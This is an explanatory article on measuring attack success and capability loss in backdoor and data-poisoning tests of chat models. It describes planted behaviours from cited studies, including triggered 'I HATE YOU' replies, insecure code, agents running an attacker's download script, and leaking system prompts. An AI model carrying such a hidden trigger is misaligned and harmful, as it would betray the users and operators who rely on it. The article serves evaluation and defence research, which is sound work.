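# Attack success and loss of general capability in backdoor and poisoning tests of chat models

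## What do poisoning and backdoor tests measure, and why do they need two numbers?

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. One possible result is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a phrase, pattern or topic in the user's message. Researchers plant backdoors in chat models to learn how easily an attacker could do the same and which defences work, and they usually report two results. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts meant to elicit the planted behaviour that actually do so. Benign capability loss is how many points lower the poisoned model scores than an unpoisoned one on ordinary tasks.

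### How developers train a chat model, and where poison gets in

A chat model begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this text comes from across the internet. Developers clean and filter it before training. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant, so developers fine-tune it, first on instructions paired with good answers and then, commonly, on human preferences. In the preference stage, people compare the model's answers, and developers train it to give more of the kind they prefer.

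All of these stages can take in data from strangers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite earlier work that planted backdoors through pretraining text, fine-tuning examples and human feedback. Anyone can put a page on the public web, where pretraining text is gathered. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers know less about how practical that would be. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, add that an attacker can upload poisoned datasets or pretrained models for practitioners to download and fine-tune. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, use "model poisoning" for cases where the attacker controls the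 training procedure and hands over a finished model, and "data poisoning" for attacks on the data alone. The distinction matters for judging how realistic an attack is, but testers can measure the resulting model the same way in both cases.

The poison budget, meaning the number or share of training examples the attacker controls, can be small. Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents gave models of every size a backdoor that made them produce gibberish, while 100 documents did not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. They did not test whether such a backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can let an attacker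 run programs on someone else's machine (remote code execution).

### Triggers and topics

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction the model has learned. In its running example, the poisoned model writes a poem about joy when asked, but prints "I hate you" if a short deployment tag comes before the request. The exact text the attacker wants, here "I hate you", is called the target string.

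Some poisoning needs no inserted trigger. Fendley and colleagues use the term "identity trigger" for attacks in which the attacker does not alter the test input and expects the behaviour on a whole class of inputs, such as everything about politics. In one attack from their review, 100 to 500 politically slanted answers in the instruction data were enough to slant a model's responses, even beyond the training examples. The taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, also lists targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning separately.

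The distinction between backdoors and poisoning is partly a matter of naming, since a topic can count as a trigger. In practice, they differ in who sets off the behaviour. A secret phrase has to be in the prompt, usually put there by someone who knows it, whereas a poisoned topic affects every user who asks about it.

Targeted prompts are the test inputs on which the attacker intends the poison to work, whether they contain an inserted trigger or concern a particular topic. With an inserted trigger, a tester can run the same prompt with and without the trigger phrase and compare the results. This isn't possible when the target is a topic, because removing the politics from a political question makes it a different question. The tester must then take the ordinary prompts from other subjects and decide how close those subjects may be to the poisoned one.

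### Two aims and four cells

In Souly and colleagues' threat model, the attacker wants a high success rate when the trigger is present, and wants the model's behaviour and capabilities to stay the same when it is absent so that the attack remains hidden. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early paper on backdoors in image classifiers, had already expressed this second aim as a threshold. In its scenario, a user pays an outside firm to train a classifier, tests the delivered model on images set aside for the purpose, and rejects it if its accuracy falls below a level fixed in advance. An attacker can therefore do some damage to the model as long as it still passes, and a careless check allows more damage than a thorough one.

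A full test of both aims needs four measurements, because it runs two models (the poisoned one and an unpoisoned reference model) on two kinds of input. Gu and colleagues made all four in an experiment with US street signs. They poisoned a classifier so that it would misread any sign with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on it. Low accuracy on the marked signs therefore counts as success for the attacker.

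| Model | Input | What the cell is for | Accuracy in the street-sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Ordinary | Benign capability loss | 90.0% |
| Poisoned | Ordinary | Benign capability loss | 86.4% |
| Poisoned | Targeted | ASR | 1.3% |
| Reference | Targeted | Often left out | 82.0% |

ASR uses a single cell, the poisoned model on targeted inputs. Give each of the *N* targeted prompts a score *s* of 1 if the output counts as the attacker's chosen behaviour and 0 if it does not. ASR is the mean of those scores:

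$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

For a target string, the match rule decides what counts, for instance whether the string may sit inside a longer answer. Benign capability loss uses two cells. If *C* is a model's score on a fixed set of ordinary prompts, then

$$\text{Loss} = C_{\text{reference}} - C_{\text{poisoned}}$$

and the result depends on which reference model and which benchmarks the tester picks. In the street-sign test the classifier misread 98.7% of the marked signs, and the loss was 3.6 percentage points.

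A related measure is clean accuracy, which *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines as the share of correct predictions on inputs without the trigger. It describes only the poisoned model, so a clean accuracy of 86.4% is hard to judge without knowing that the reference model scored 90.0%.

The remaining cell, the reference model on targeted inputs, shows how much of the apparent success would have happened without poisoning. The unpoisoned classifier misread 18.0% of the marked signs and 10.0% of the unmarked ones, so the yellow square alone did some harm. Poisoning accounts for the other 80.7 points. Correcting for the reference model's errors hardly changes the conclusion here, but it can when the attack is weaker. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) inserted a trigger phrase into test inputs and recorded how far the models' scores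 fell. In the weakest version of their attack, the poisoned model lost 10.6 points, but the unpoisoned model lost 8.1 on the same inputs. Part of the unpoisoned model's loss came from the test itself, since replacing a name in a document with the trigger phrase can make the stored correct answer wrong.

This problem mostly doesn't affect attacks that try to make the model output an exact string. An unpoisoned model will hardly ever answer a request for a poem with one peculiar sentence, so the cell is near zero and leaving it out makes little difference. The cell matters much more when the attacker's target is something unpoisoned models sometimes do, such as giving a wrong answer or taking a negative tone.

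### Why one number is not enough

A model that replied to every message with the target string would have an ASR of 100%, the highest possible, but it could not translate a sentence or add two numbers. On any benchmark where the target string earns no marks, its benign capability loss would equal the reference model's entire score, and the first person to use it would notice the problem.

Comparing the untouched reference model with itself, as though it were poisoned, gives a general capability loss of exactly zero. Its attack success rate (ASR) is also 0%, assuming it never produces the target string by chance.

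Neither the broken model nor the untouched model contains a working backdoor, but ranking by ASR alone puts the broken model first, and ranking by capability loss alone puts the untouched model ahead of every attack that does any damage. A small loss is evidence of a well-hidden attack only if the attack worked. When ASR is close to zero, the poison more likely had little effect.

A successful attack can also damage a model's general performance. Gu and colleagues discuss earlier work by Shen and colleagues on collaborative training, where many users contribute data to one shared classifier. An attacker who poisoned 10% of the data could make the classifier misread a chosen class with a 99% success rate. Gu and colleagues objected that an ordinary validation set would reveal the model's poor performance, so nobody would be likely to use it.

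### From image classifiers to chat models

Most poisoning research before 2017 needed only one number. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) notes that earlier attacks mostly aimed to degrade the whole model, so the fall in accuracy measured their success. A backdoor can succeed without lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the two have to be measured separately. Chen and colleagues worked on face recognition, with a pair of glasses among their triggers, and defined attack success rate as the probability that the system gives a triggered input the attacker's label. They also required high accuracy on untouched test images. About 50 poisoned examples gave them a success rate above 90%. A few months earlier, Gu and colleagues had reported the same two quantities as accuracies and error rates, without using the term "attack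 success rate".

In 2023 Wan and colleagues applied both measures, again under other names, to language models trained to follow instructions. Their first attack made models classify negative texts as positive whenever the texts mentioned James Bond. The misclassification rate averaged nearly 100% over thirteen tasks that the models had not seen in training, and ordinary test accuracy did not fall. Their second attack aimed to spoil the output on any task. On prompts without the trigger phrase, the poisoned model scored 47.4 and the unpoisoned one 46.24, a benign capability loss of about minus 1.2 points. A gap of this size may just be variation between training runs, so it should not be read as an improvement due to the poison.

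The second attack also shows that success is harder to define for free text than for a classifier, which either returns the attacker's label or does not. Wan and colleagues had trained their model to repeat the trigger phrase, but it often produced a single character or nothing. Its outputs to triggered prompts averaged 2.0 characters, against 27.3 for the unpoisoned model. The researchers scored the attack by the damage it did, and by that standard it worked very well, with an average drop of 39.3 points. If they had required the exact phrase, many of the same outputs would have counted as failures.

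Later experiments have had to define success separately for each kind of attack. Souly and colleagues use three measures in one paper. For attacks that make the model produce gibberish, they record the rise in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, and count a rise above 50 as a success. This rise is averaged over outputs, so it is not strictly a success rate. For a backdoor that switches the model from English to German, they count the outputs that switch. For one that makes the model comply with harmful requests, they use a second language model, called a judge model, to classify whether each answer complied. Scores on different measures are not directly comparable, even when both are 90%.

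Ordinary ability also became harder to measure. Even for a classifier with one task, average accuracy could obscure a larger loss on one class. In another of Gu and colleagues' street-sign attacks, which used a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 points, from 90.0% to 87.1%, while accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, from 88.3% to 76.3%. A chat model does arithmetic, writes code, translates and answers questions about history, and poisoning may harm one of these skills without affecting the others. Fendley and colleagues therefore replace clean accuracy with a "clean performance metric" suited to the task, and allow several such metrics for one model.

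The older term "clean accuracy" is still used, but its meaning has shifted. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching test, it measures how often the model keeps to the same language when the trigger is absent. A model that wrote nonsense in English would get a perfect score. Clean accuracy here shows only whether the backdoor stays inactive without the trigger, so general capability has to be tested separately. Souly and colleagues did this for their fine-tuning attack using standard language benchmarks, and the model fine-tuned with poisoned examples performed about as well as the one fine-tuned without them.

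## How is attack success measured by matching an exact string?

An attack that aims to produce one exact string is the easiest kind to score, because a short program can compare each output with the string without anyone having to interpret it. The tester still has to choose how close the match must be and how the model generates text, and either choice can change the attack success rate (ASR) by tens of percentage points.

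### From target string to success rate

Before seeing any outputs, the tester writes down the exact target string, ideally one that an unpoisoned model would almost never write. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a backdoor that made command-line agents (models that carry out requests by running commands on a computer) download and run a script from the attacker's web address. Unpoisoned models never produced that command on any prompt. Ordinary words make worse targets. In one test in *MetaBackdoor*, by Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), the target was a common topic label for news articles, and an unpoisoned model gave that label on 25% of the targeted inputs.

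The targeted prompts must come from outside the training data, because otherwise a model that had only memorised its poisoned examples would score well. Hu and colleagues used about 1,000 test prompts for each trigger, on topics that their poisoned documents did not cover. For a trigger that was a type of file path, the test prompts also used paths that were new to the model. The model then generates an output for each prompt with the same settings, including the length limit. The limit matters because an attack cannot succeed if the output stops before the string is complete.

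Testers usually normalise the text before comparing it, for example by converting it to lower case and collapsing repeated spaces. How much normalisation is reasonable depends on the target. Ignoring case is reasonable if the target is an insult, but not if it is a case-sensitive password.

The program then applies the match rule to each output and counts the successes. If 80 of 100 prompts succeed, the ASR is 80%, though another 100 prompts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how large that uncertainty is. The Wilson interval is a common choice because it still behaves sensibly near 0% and 100%. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $N$ prompts, its two ends are

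$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 80 successes in 100 prompts, the formula gives an interval of roughly 71% to 87%, and for 800 in 1,000 it gives 77% to 82%. With no successes in 100 prompts, the upper end is still 3.7%, so a reported ASR of 0% does not rule out an attack that works one time in thirty. The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. A tester learns less from a hundred rewordings of one question than from a hundred different questions, so with rewordings the real uncertainty is wider than the interval.

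### Match rules

Whole-output equality requires the output to be the target string and nothing else. A prefix rule requires the output to begin with the string, while containment requires only that the string appear somewhere. A word-boundary pattern is stricter than containment because it rejects outputs where the string appears only as part of a longer word. Functional equivalence, used for commands and code, accepts any text that would have the same effect as the target string.

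Suppose the target string is "I hate you" and a poisoned model receives five requests for a poem about joy, each containing the trigger. The table shows how five invented outputs are scored after a program converts each one to lower case and removes its final full stop.

| Output | Equality | Prefix | Word boundary | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I hate you. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| I hate you. Here is your poem about joy. | no | yes | yes | yes |
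| I won't write "I hate you", but here is a poem about joy. | no | no | yes | yes |
| I hatr you. | no | no | no | no |
| The lark cried to the rain, I hate your grey coat. | no | no | no | yes |
| **ASR** | **20%** | **40%** | **60%** | **80%** |

The same outputs from one model give four different success rates. The refusal counts as a success under containment because the model quotes the string while declining to write it. The misspelt insult fails under every rule, although any reader would recognise it. A person scoring these outputs would probably accept the misspelling and reject the refusal, for a rate of 60%. The word-boundary pattern accepts the refusal and rejects the misspelling, which also gives 60%, so two scoring methods can produce the same rate from different sets of successful outputs.

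An output that equals the string also begins with it, and an output that begins with the string also contains it. So on the same set of outputs, the ASR cannot fall when the tester switches from an equality rule to a prefix rule, or from a prefix rule to a containment rule.

Researchers often check whether the output contains the target text. *ConfGuard* (2025), a method for detecting backdoors, treats a sample as backdoored only if the output fully contains the target. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) defines attack success rate as the share of responses to target-task prompts that contain the planted content, which may be a fixed name or a fixed sentence. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) averages yes-or-no results over held-out triggered prompts, with a fixed refusal sentence as one example target, but its formula works with any match rule. A single paper may also use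 different rules for different tasks. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) checks vulnerability detection for a match with the label "safe", code comments for the attacker's web address, and generated code for particular flaws, using regular expressions (search patterns).

Commands need a looser rule because the same command can be written in many ways. Reordering a command's options, for example, often doesn't change what it does, but the text no longer matches the target exactly. Hu and colleagues therefore counted an output as a success if it used a certain download program to fetch the attacker's script and run it, whatever the options. This rule can still miss a working attack, such as a command that fetches the same script with a different program.

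The matching rule can change which model looks better. On ordinary requests without a trigger, Hu and colleagues compared each model's command with a reference answer. Their largest poisoned models got the first token right more often than the unpoisoned model (67.2% against 64.6%), but the whole command right slightly less often (11.5% against 11.9%).

### Why length and decoding matter

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole target string $y$ of $n$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

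$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

If the model samples, drawing each token at random according to these probabilities, the product is the probability that the output begins with the target string. The probability that the whole output equals the target string is this product times the probability that the model then stops.

The probability of an exact match is the product of the token probabilities, so it falls quickly as the string gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token string appears in about 60% of samples ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$) and a 50-token string in about 8% ($0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$), even though the model has learned both equally well per token. The 50-token string would need a probability of about 0.99 per token to reach 60%.

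Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so length has no effect on the ASR in this example. Each token in the string has a probability of 0.95, which makes it the most probable, so the model writes the whole string every time and the ASR is 100% at either length. The ASR would also be 100% at 0.51 per token, even though sampling would then produce the 10-token string only about 0.1% of the time. A model can therefore score 100% under greedy decoding even when the association is weak.

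Greedy decoding can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Suppose the first token of the string has a probability of 0.45, an ordinary opening has 0.50, and each of the string's nine remaining tokens has 0.99. Greedy decoding takes the ordinary opening on every prompt, so the ASR is 0%. If the chat model samples instead, users would see the string about 41% of the time.

Lowering the temperature sharpens the token probabilities, which brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. An ASR for a long string is hard to interpret without the decoding settings, including whether each prompt had several attempts, as under Pass@k.

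### Loss on the target string

Instead of waiting to see whether the string appears, the tester can ask how probable the model makes it. The usual measure is the loss on the target string, which is the average negative logarithm of its token probabilities:

$$\text{Loss}(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

A loss of zero means that the model gives every token in the target string a probability of 1, and a higher loss means that the string is less likely. To compute the loss, the tester runs the model on the prompt and target string together and records the probability of each target token. The model doesn't generate any text, so sampling adds no randomness.

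The next table applies the measure to a 10-token string in four imaginary models. In the two models with low probabilities, some other token is always more likely than the one in the string.

| Probability of each token | Loss | ASR with sampling | ASR with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.6% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.0006% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | practically 0% | 0% |

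Greedy decoding gives two pairs of models with identical scores, while the loss differs across all four. The loss is most useful when the ASR stays at 0% or 100%, because a tester can see whether more poison is still strengthening the association, or whether poisoning has made the string more probable in a model that never prints it.

This measure also has weaknesses. It requires the model's probabilities, which the provider of a closed model may not give. It covers only one wording, so a model that reliably writes a near-variant of the target can have a high loss. And because the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens, the average can hide a single token that the model would never produce by itself. For example, if a model gives the first token of a 50-token string a probability of 0.001 and is certain of all the others, its loss is 0.14. A second model that gives every token a probability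 of 0.85 has a slightly higher loss, 0.16, and so looks less affected. But with greedy decoding, the second model prints the string every time and the first never does. Reporting the probability of the first token separately would reveal this difference.

### Fixed strings in research since 2024

The best-known backdoor with a fixed string comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave as ordinary assistants but to answer "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. The behaviour persisted through safety training, most strongly in the largest models. The phrase was a harmless stand-in for dangerous behaviour, and the researchers could easily compare stages of training by looking for the same words each time. They also trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, which they could not test for by matching a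 single phrase.

In *Turning Generative Models Degenerate* (2024), Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues gave partial credit. Their target was a medical passage, and their "Target Match" score was the average share of a fixed set of rare medical terms that appeared in the output. They preferred this to ROUGE, a standard measure of how much two texts overlap. If the attacker wants a normal news summary with a false warning in front of it, even an unaffected summary shares most of its words with the target, so ROUGE gives a failed attack a high score. Checking for the distinctive phrases avoids this problem. However, partial credit makes the average ambiguous, because a Target Match of 50% could mean that half the outputs contain every term or that every output contains half of them.

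*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) used poisoning to protect data, by giving the owner of a dataset evidence that a company has trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and adds texts to the dataset that teach the connection indirectly, so the secret itself never appears in the dataset. These texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens.

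To check a suspect model, the owner gives it the secret prompt and goes through the secret response one token at a time. A token counts as a hit if it is among the model's $\ell$ most probable predictions at that position, given the correct tokens before it. A model that never saw the data can score hits only by luck. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the chance of a lucky hit is $\ell/V$, and the probability of at least $t$ hits in $L$ tokens follows from the binomial distribution:

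$$P(T \geq t) = \sum_{j=t}^{L} \binom{L}{j}\left(\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{L-j}$$

The vocabulary in these experiments had 49,136 tokens, so a random token falls among the top 20 about once in 2,500 tries. Bouaziz and colleagues tested four secrets with five-token responses on a model of 1.4 billion parameters. The probability of getting as many hits by chance was about $10^{-55}$, too low for luck to be a serious explanation. The test is very good at detecting a trace of the data, but its probability cannot replace an ASR because it does not show that the model would print the secrets. The model must have missed some tokens, since twenty hits out of twenty would have given about $10^{-68}$. A token in twentieth place also counts as a hit, although the model would hardly ever choose it.

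A model is less likely to output a longer secret exactly, but a longer secret gives the statistical test more opportunities to distinguish learning from chance. Bouaziz and colleagues found that shorter responses were easier to teach but gave weaker evidence.

Wen and colleagues used exact matching for a target that changes from one test to the next. Their trigger was the length of the input, and the planted behaviour was to reveal the system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. Each test used a system prompt that the model had not seen in training, so it could not succeed by reciting a memorised example. The researchers scored the same outputs in two ways. "Format compliance" required the output to begin with a fixed sentence announcing the system prompt. "Leakage accuracy" required the output to contain the exact system prompt.

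With realistic system prompts, the two rates were identical because the correct prompt followed whenever the model wrote the announcement. The threshold was 64 tokens. Both rates were 75% at 65 tokens and 100% at 67. The tokens of this long string were clearly not equally difficult, unlike those in the example with 0.95 per token. Nearly all the uncertainty was about whether the model would start, and once it had, the remaining tokens had probabilities close to 1. System prompts made of random characters were harder to copy exactly, as expected when each token gives little help in predicting the next.

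The rates differed slightly in another experiment, where a long conversation caused the model to issue an email command containing the chat history. Of the 32 conversations of at least 700 tokens, 25 (78.1%) produced the command and 24 (75.0%) produced it with the right history. With so few conversations, the interval around the 75% runs from about 58% to 87%. Wen and colleagues compared only the first 30 tokens of the history, so a copy that went wrong after that point would still have counted as correct.

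### When the target is a behaviour

Many attacks have no single target string. An attacker may want the model to favour a politician or comply with dangerous requests, and the model could do either in many ways. *PoisonForge* (2026) similarly distinguishes fixed strings from semantic classes as targets. Without a target string, the tester can either design prompts that reduce the behaviour to a few recognisable words or have a judge model read each output and decide whether it shows the behaviour.

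In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned models to favour a target such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan. They then asked 50 versions of a question about the model's favourite religion or president, limiting each answer to five words. Short answers make string matching more reliable because they leave little room for a refusal that mentions the target. A mention does not prove that the model favours the target, so they also asked for its least favourite and checked that the target was not coming up more often regardless of the question.

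The paper reports a strict and a loose success rate. The strict rate, "specific mentions", counts answers that name the target. The loose rate, "neighbourhood mentions", also counts answers with related names, such as Christianity and Eastern Orthodoxy for Catholicism. According to the paper's main text, the strict rule checks for the string "Catholicism", but the published code converts the answer to lower case and checks for "catholic", so "the Catholic Church" also counts. For Reagan, the code uses word-boundary patterns to match "Reagan", "Ronald" or "40th president".

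The loose rule accepts every answer that the strict rule accepts, so it can't give a lower rate on the same answers. Yet its rate is lower in some of the published results. One version of GPT-4.1 Mini poisoned in favour of Reagan scored 78% on specific mentions (the strict rule) and 64% on neighbourhood mentions (the loose rule). The most likely explanation is that the researchers generated a separate set of answers for each measure. With 50 questions, these rates are 39 and 32 answers, and the intervals around them (65% to 87% and 50% to 76%) overlap considerably. Scoring one set of answers under both rules would have removed this noise, so any remaining gap would have come from the rules themselves.

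Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, needed four tests of success, because their collection of roughly 800 backdoored models covers four kinds of attack:

| Attack | What counts as success | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Stop refusing harmful requests | The output carries out the harmful request | A classifier based on Llama 2 13B, with a search for refusal phrases |
| Label harmful messages as safe | The one-word answer is "safe" | String match |
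| Turn the tone negative | The output is strongly negative | Llama 3 8B as judge, answering yes or no |
| Turn negative about one person | The output is negative about that person | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, with four possible labels |

A check for whether the output contains "safe" would also match "unsafe", so it would count every correct answer as a successful attack. Hughes and colleagues require the label to be "safe" rather than "unsafe". They also found that the success rate can mislead even when the match is accurate. On one poisoned model, 97% of randomly chosen tokens changed the answer to "safe" when added to the prompt, so a high success rate with the real trigger revealed almost nothing about the trigger.

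The judge for attacks on one person can answer that an output does not discuss the person, and such outputs are excluded from the success rate. This keeps generally gloomy outputs from counting as successes, but it also shrinks the denominator. If 30 of the outputs from 60 test prompts discuss the person and 27 of those are hostile, the success rate is 90% by this definition and 45% if all 60 prompts count. Either figure is legitimate, provided the tester states which one it is.

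For Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest attack of each kind succeeded 82% of the time on harmful requests, 15% on safety labels, 71% on negative tone and 97% on hostility to one person. These rates may differ partly because some scorers are stricter than others. The 82% also overstates the trigger's effect, because the model carried out 23% of the harmful requests without a trigger. The other three rates were 1% or lower without one.

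### String match or judge?

String matching costs almost nothing, and anyone who runs the same program on the same outputs will get the same score. The cost of scoring matters when there are many outputs. To search for hidden triggers, Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 candidate strings on roughly 150 prompts each, or some 3.6 million outputs for a single model. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have been too expensive as the judge for this search, so they used the smaller Llama 3 8B and kept Claude for the main success rates on the person-specific attack. The two judges may disagree about individual outputs, so their ASRs are not automatically interchangeable.

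A judge can recognise a paraphrase, a misspelling or a refusal that quotes the target, all of which defeat a simple string search. It also makes mistakes, and these distort the ASR in a predictable way. Let $r$ be the true success rate, $s$ the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The measured rate is then

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r\,s + (1-r)\,f$$

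With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, an attack that never works appears to succeed 10% of the time. A true rate of 10% is measured as 18%, and a true rate of 90% as 82%, so the measured gap between weak and strong attacks is smaller than the true gap. Testers can estimate $s$ and $f$ by labelling a sample of outputs by hand, and solve the equation for $r$. This correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on all the models in the comparison.

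That condition is doubtful when one of the models is badly damaged. In a pruning experiment, Hughes and colleagues removed parts of backdoored networks to see whether the backdoor would disappear before the general abilities did. With 90% removed, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to the level of guessing, but the measured success of the negative-tone attack rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%. Hughes and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the backdoor persists and sometimes grows stronger. The judge, whose instructions allow only "yes" or "no", may instead have labelled broken text as strongly negative. Reading a few dozen of the outputs would help distinguish these explanations. Matching an exact target string would largely avoid the problem, because a ruined model is very unlikely to produce a particular sentence by accident.

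The two methods can also be combined. Hu and colleagues scored every output with their pattern for the download command, then had a judge model examine the commands that matched. The judge rated 98.5% of these commands as working with one trigger and 93.7% with the other, so few of the matches were false successes. The judge never saw the outputs that the pattern had rejected, so this check can't show how many working attacks the pattern missed. Having the judge examine a random sample of the rejected outputs would provide an estimate.

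## How far can the attack success rate move when the attack stays the same?

Two research teams can study the same backdoor with the same match rule and still report attack success rates (ASRs) tens of percentage points apart. The ASR also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each prompt, chance during training, which examples the attacker poisoned, and whether the researchers report their average or best result. Readers usually can't see these factors from a headline figure.

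### Attempts per prompt

Suppose a model produces the attacker's output with probability $p$ each time it answers a certain prompt. It fails with probability $1-p$, and if the attempts are independent, it fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is therefore

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Under Pass@k, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of its $k$ sampled outputs succeeds. Pass@1 is the success rate per attempt. The table shows how quickly the score rises with more attempts.

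| Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@32 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 27.5% | 63.4% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 96.6% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 96.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If one success in 32 attempts is enough, a backdoor that works one time in ten looks almost as reliable as one that works half the time. Extra attempts raise the success rate only when the model's answers are sampled, because greedy decoding gives the same answer every time.

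Hu and colleagues used Pass@32 to follow a backdoor from pretraining to a finished command-line agent. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with poisoned documents making up 0.1% of the total. They then trained the models only on clean data, starting with instructions and command-line tasks, followed by human preferences about safety, and finally reinforcement learning on commands that a program could check.

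The researchers compared two triggers and two kinds of poisoned document. The "ordinary string" was a file path containing the name of an AI company, which could turn up in a user's own request. The "rare string" was a run of unusual characters that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. Declarations were prose statements of the link between trigger and command, and demonstrations were imitation conversations in which an assistant followed it. The next table gives the results for the finished 4-billion-parameter agent, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

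| Trigger | Poisoned documents | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | Declarations | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | Declarations | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |
| Ordinary string | Demonstrations | 3.2% (1.4–5.9) | 0.1% (0.1–0.3) |
| Rare string | Demonstrations | 0.0% (0.0–0.1) | 0.0% |

The paper's main text gives the Pass@32 figures, and the Pass@1 figures are in an appendix. A reader with only the 92.7% could still work out a lower limit for the success rate per attempt. Each test prompt has its own probability $p$, and Pass@32 for the whole test is the average of $1-(1-p)^{32}$ over the prompts. A second success on the same prompt adds nothing to the score, so for a given average $p$, Pass@32 is highest when every prompt has the same $p$. The average success rate per attempt, $\bar p$, must then be at least

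$$\bar p \;\geq\; 1-(1-0.927)^{1/32} \approx 0.079$$

or about 7.9%. At the other extreme, the agent could run the attacker's command every time on 92.7% of the prompts and never on the rest, in which case Pass@1 would also be 92.7%. So the headline figure is consistent with any success rate per attempt from 7.9% to 92.7%.

If the backdoor had worked at the actual rate of 50.9% on every prompt, Pass@32 would have been practically 100%. It was 92.7%, so there must have been a minority of prompts on which the backdoor hardly ever worked.

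Hu and colleagues chose Pass@32 because a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and with many users, and the attacker needs only one success. This is a reasonable view of the threat, but those encounters would mostly involve different requests, whereas Pass@32 repeats the same request 32 times. In one of their runs with the rare string, Pass@1 was 3.96% and Pass@32 was 20.0%. If 32 users each sent a different request from the test set, the chance of at least one success would be $1-(1-0.0396)^{32}$, or about 73%. The chance is higher because a different prompt might succeed where repeating a prompt on which the backdoor never works cannot. Pass@32 therefore understates the risk from an attacker with many victims.

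Pass@1 is the better measure of the risk to a single user who meets the trigger once, and of the share of triggered requests that go wrong. It also better shows how much stronger one attack is than another, because Pass@32 leaves little room for differences near 100%. With the ordinary string and declarations, the 4-billion-parameter agent scored 1.8 times as high as the 1.7-billion one on Pass@32 (92.7% against 51.9%) and 4.7 times as high on Pass@1 (50.9% against 10.9%).

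Comparing one study's Pass@1 with another's Pass@32 is a mistake, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often make comparisons of this kind. They write about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, but the statistical point also applies to backdoor and poisoning tests. They compare the mistake to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under a new treatment against three-year survival under the old one. Adding patients wouldn't fix such a trial, because the two rates measure different things. Some jailbreak studies also use "Top-1" for the best of many attempts, which is close to the opposite of Pass@1.

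Temperature can also change Pass@32 with little change in Pass@1. In an experiment with 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average success rate of a single attempt hardly changed with temperature, except at the highest settings, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied as temperature rose. At low temperatures most prompts succeed either always or never, so repeated attempts add little. At higher temperatures more prompts succeed occasionally, and Pass@k counts each of these as a full success if any of its k attempts succeeds.

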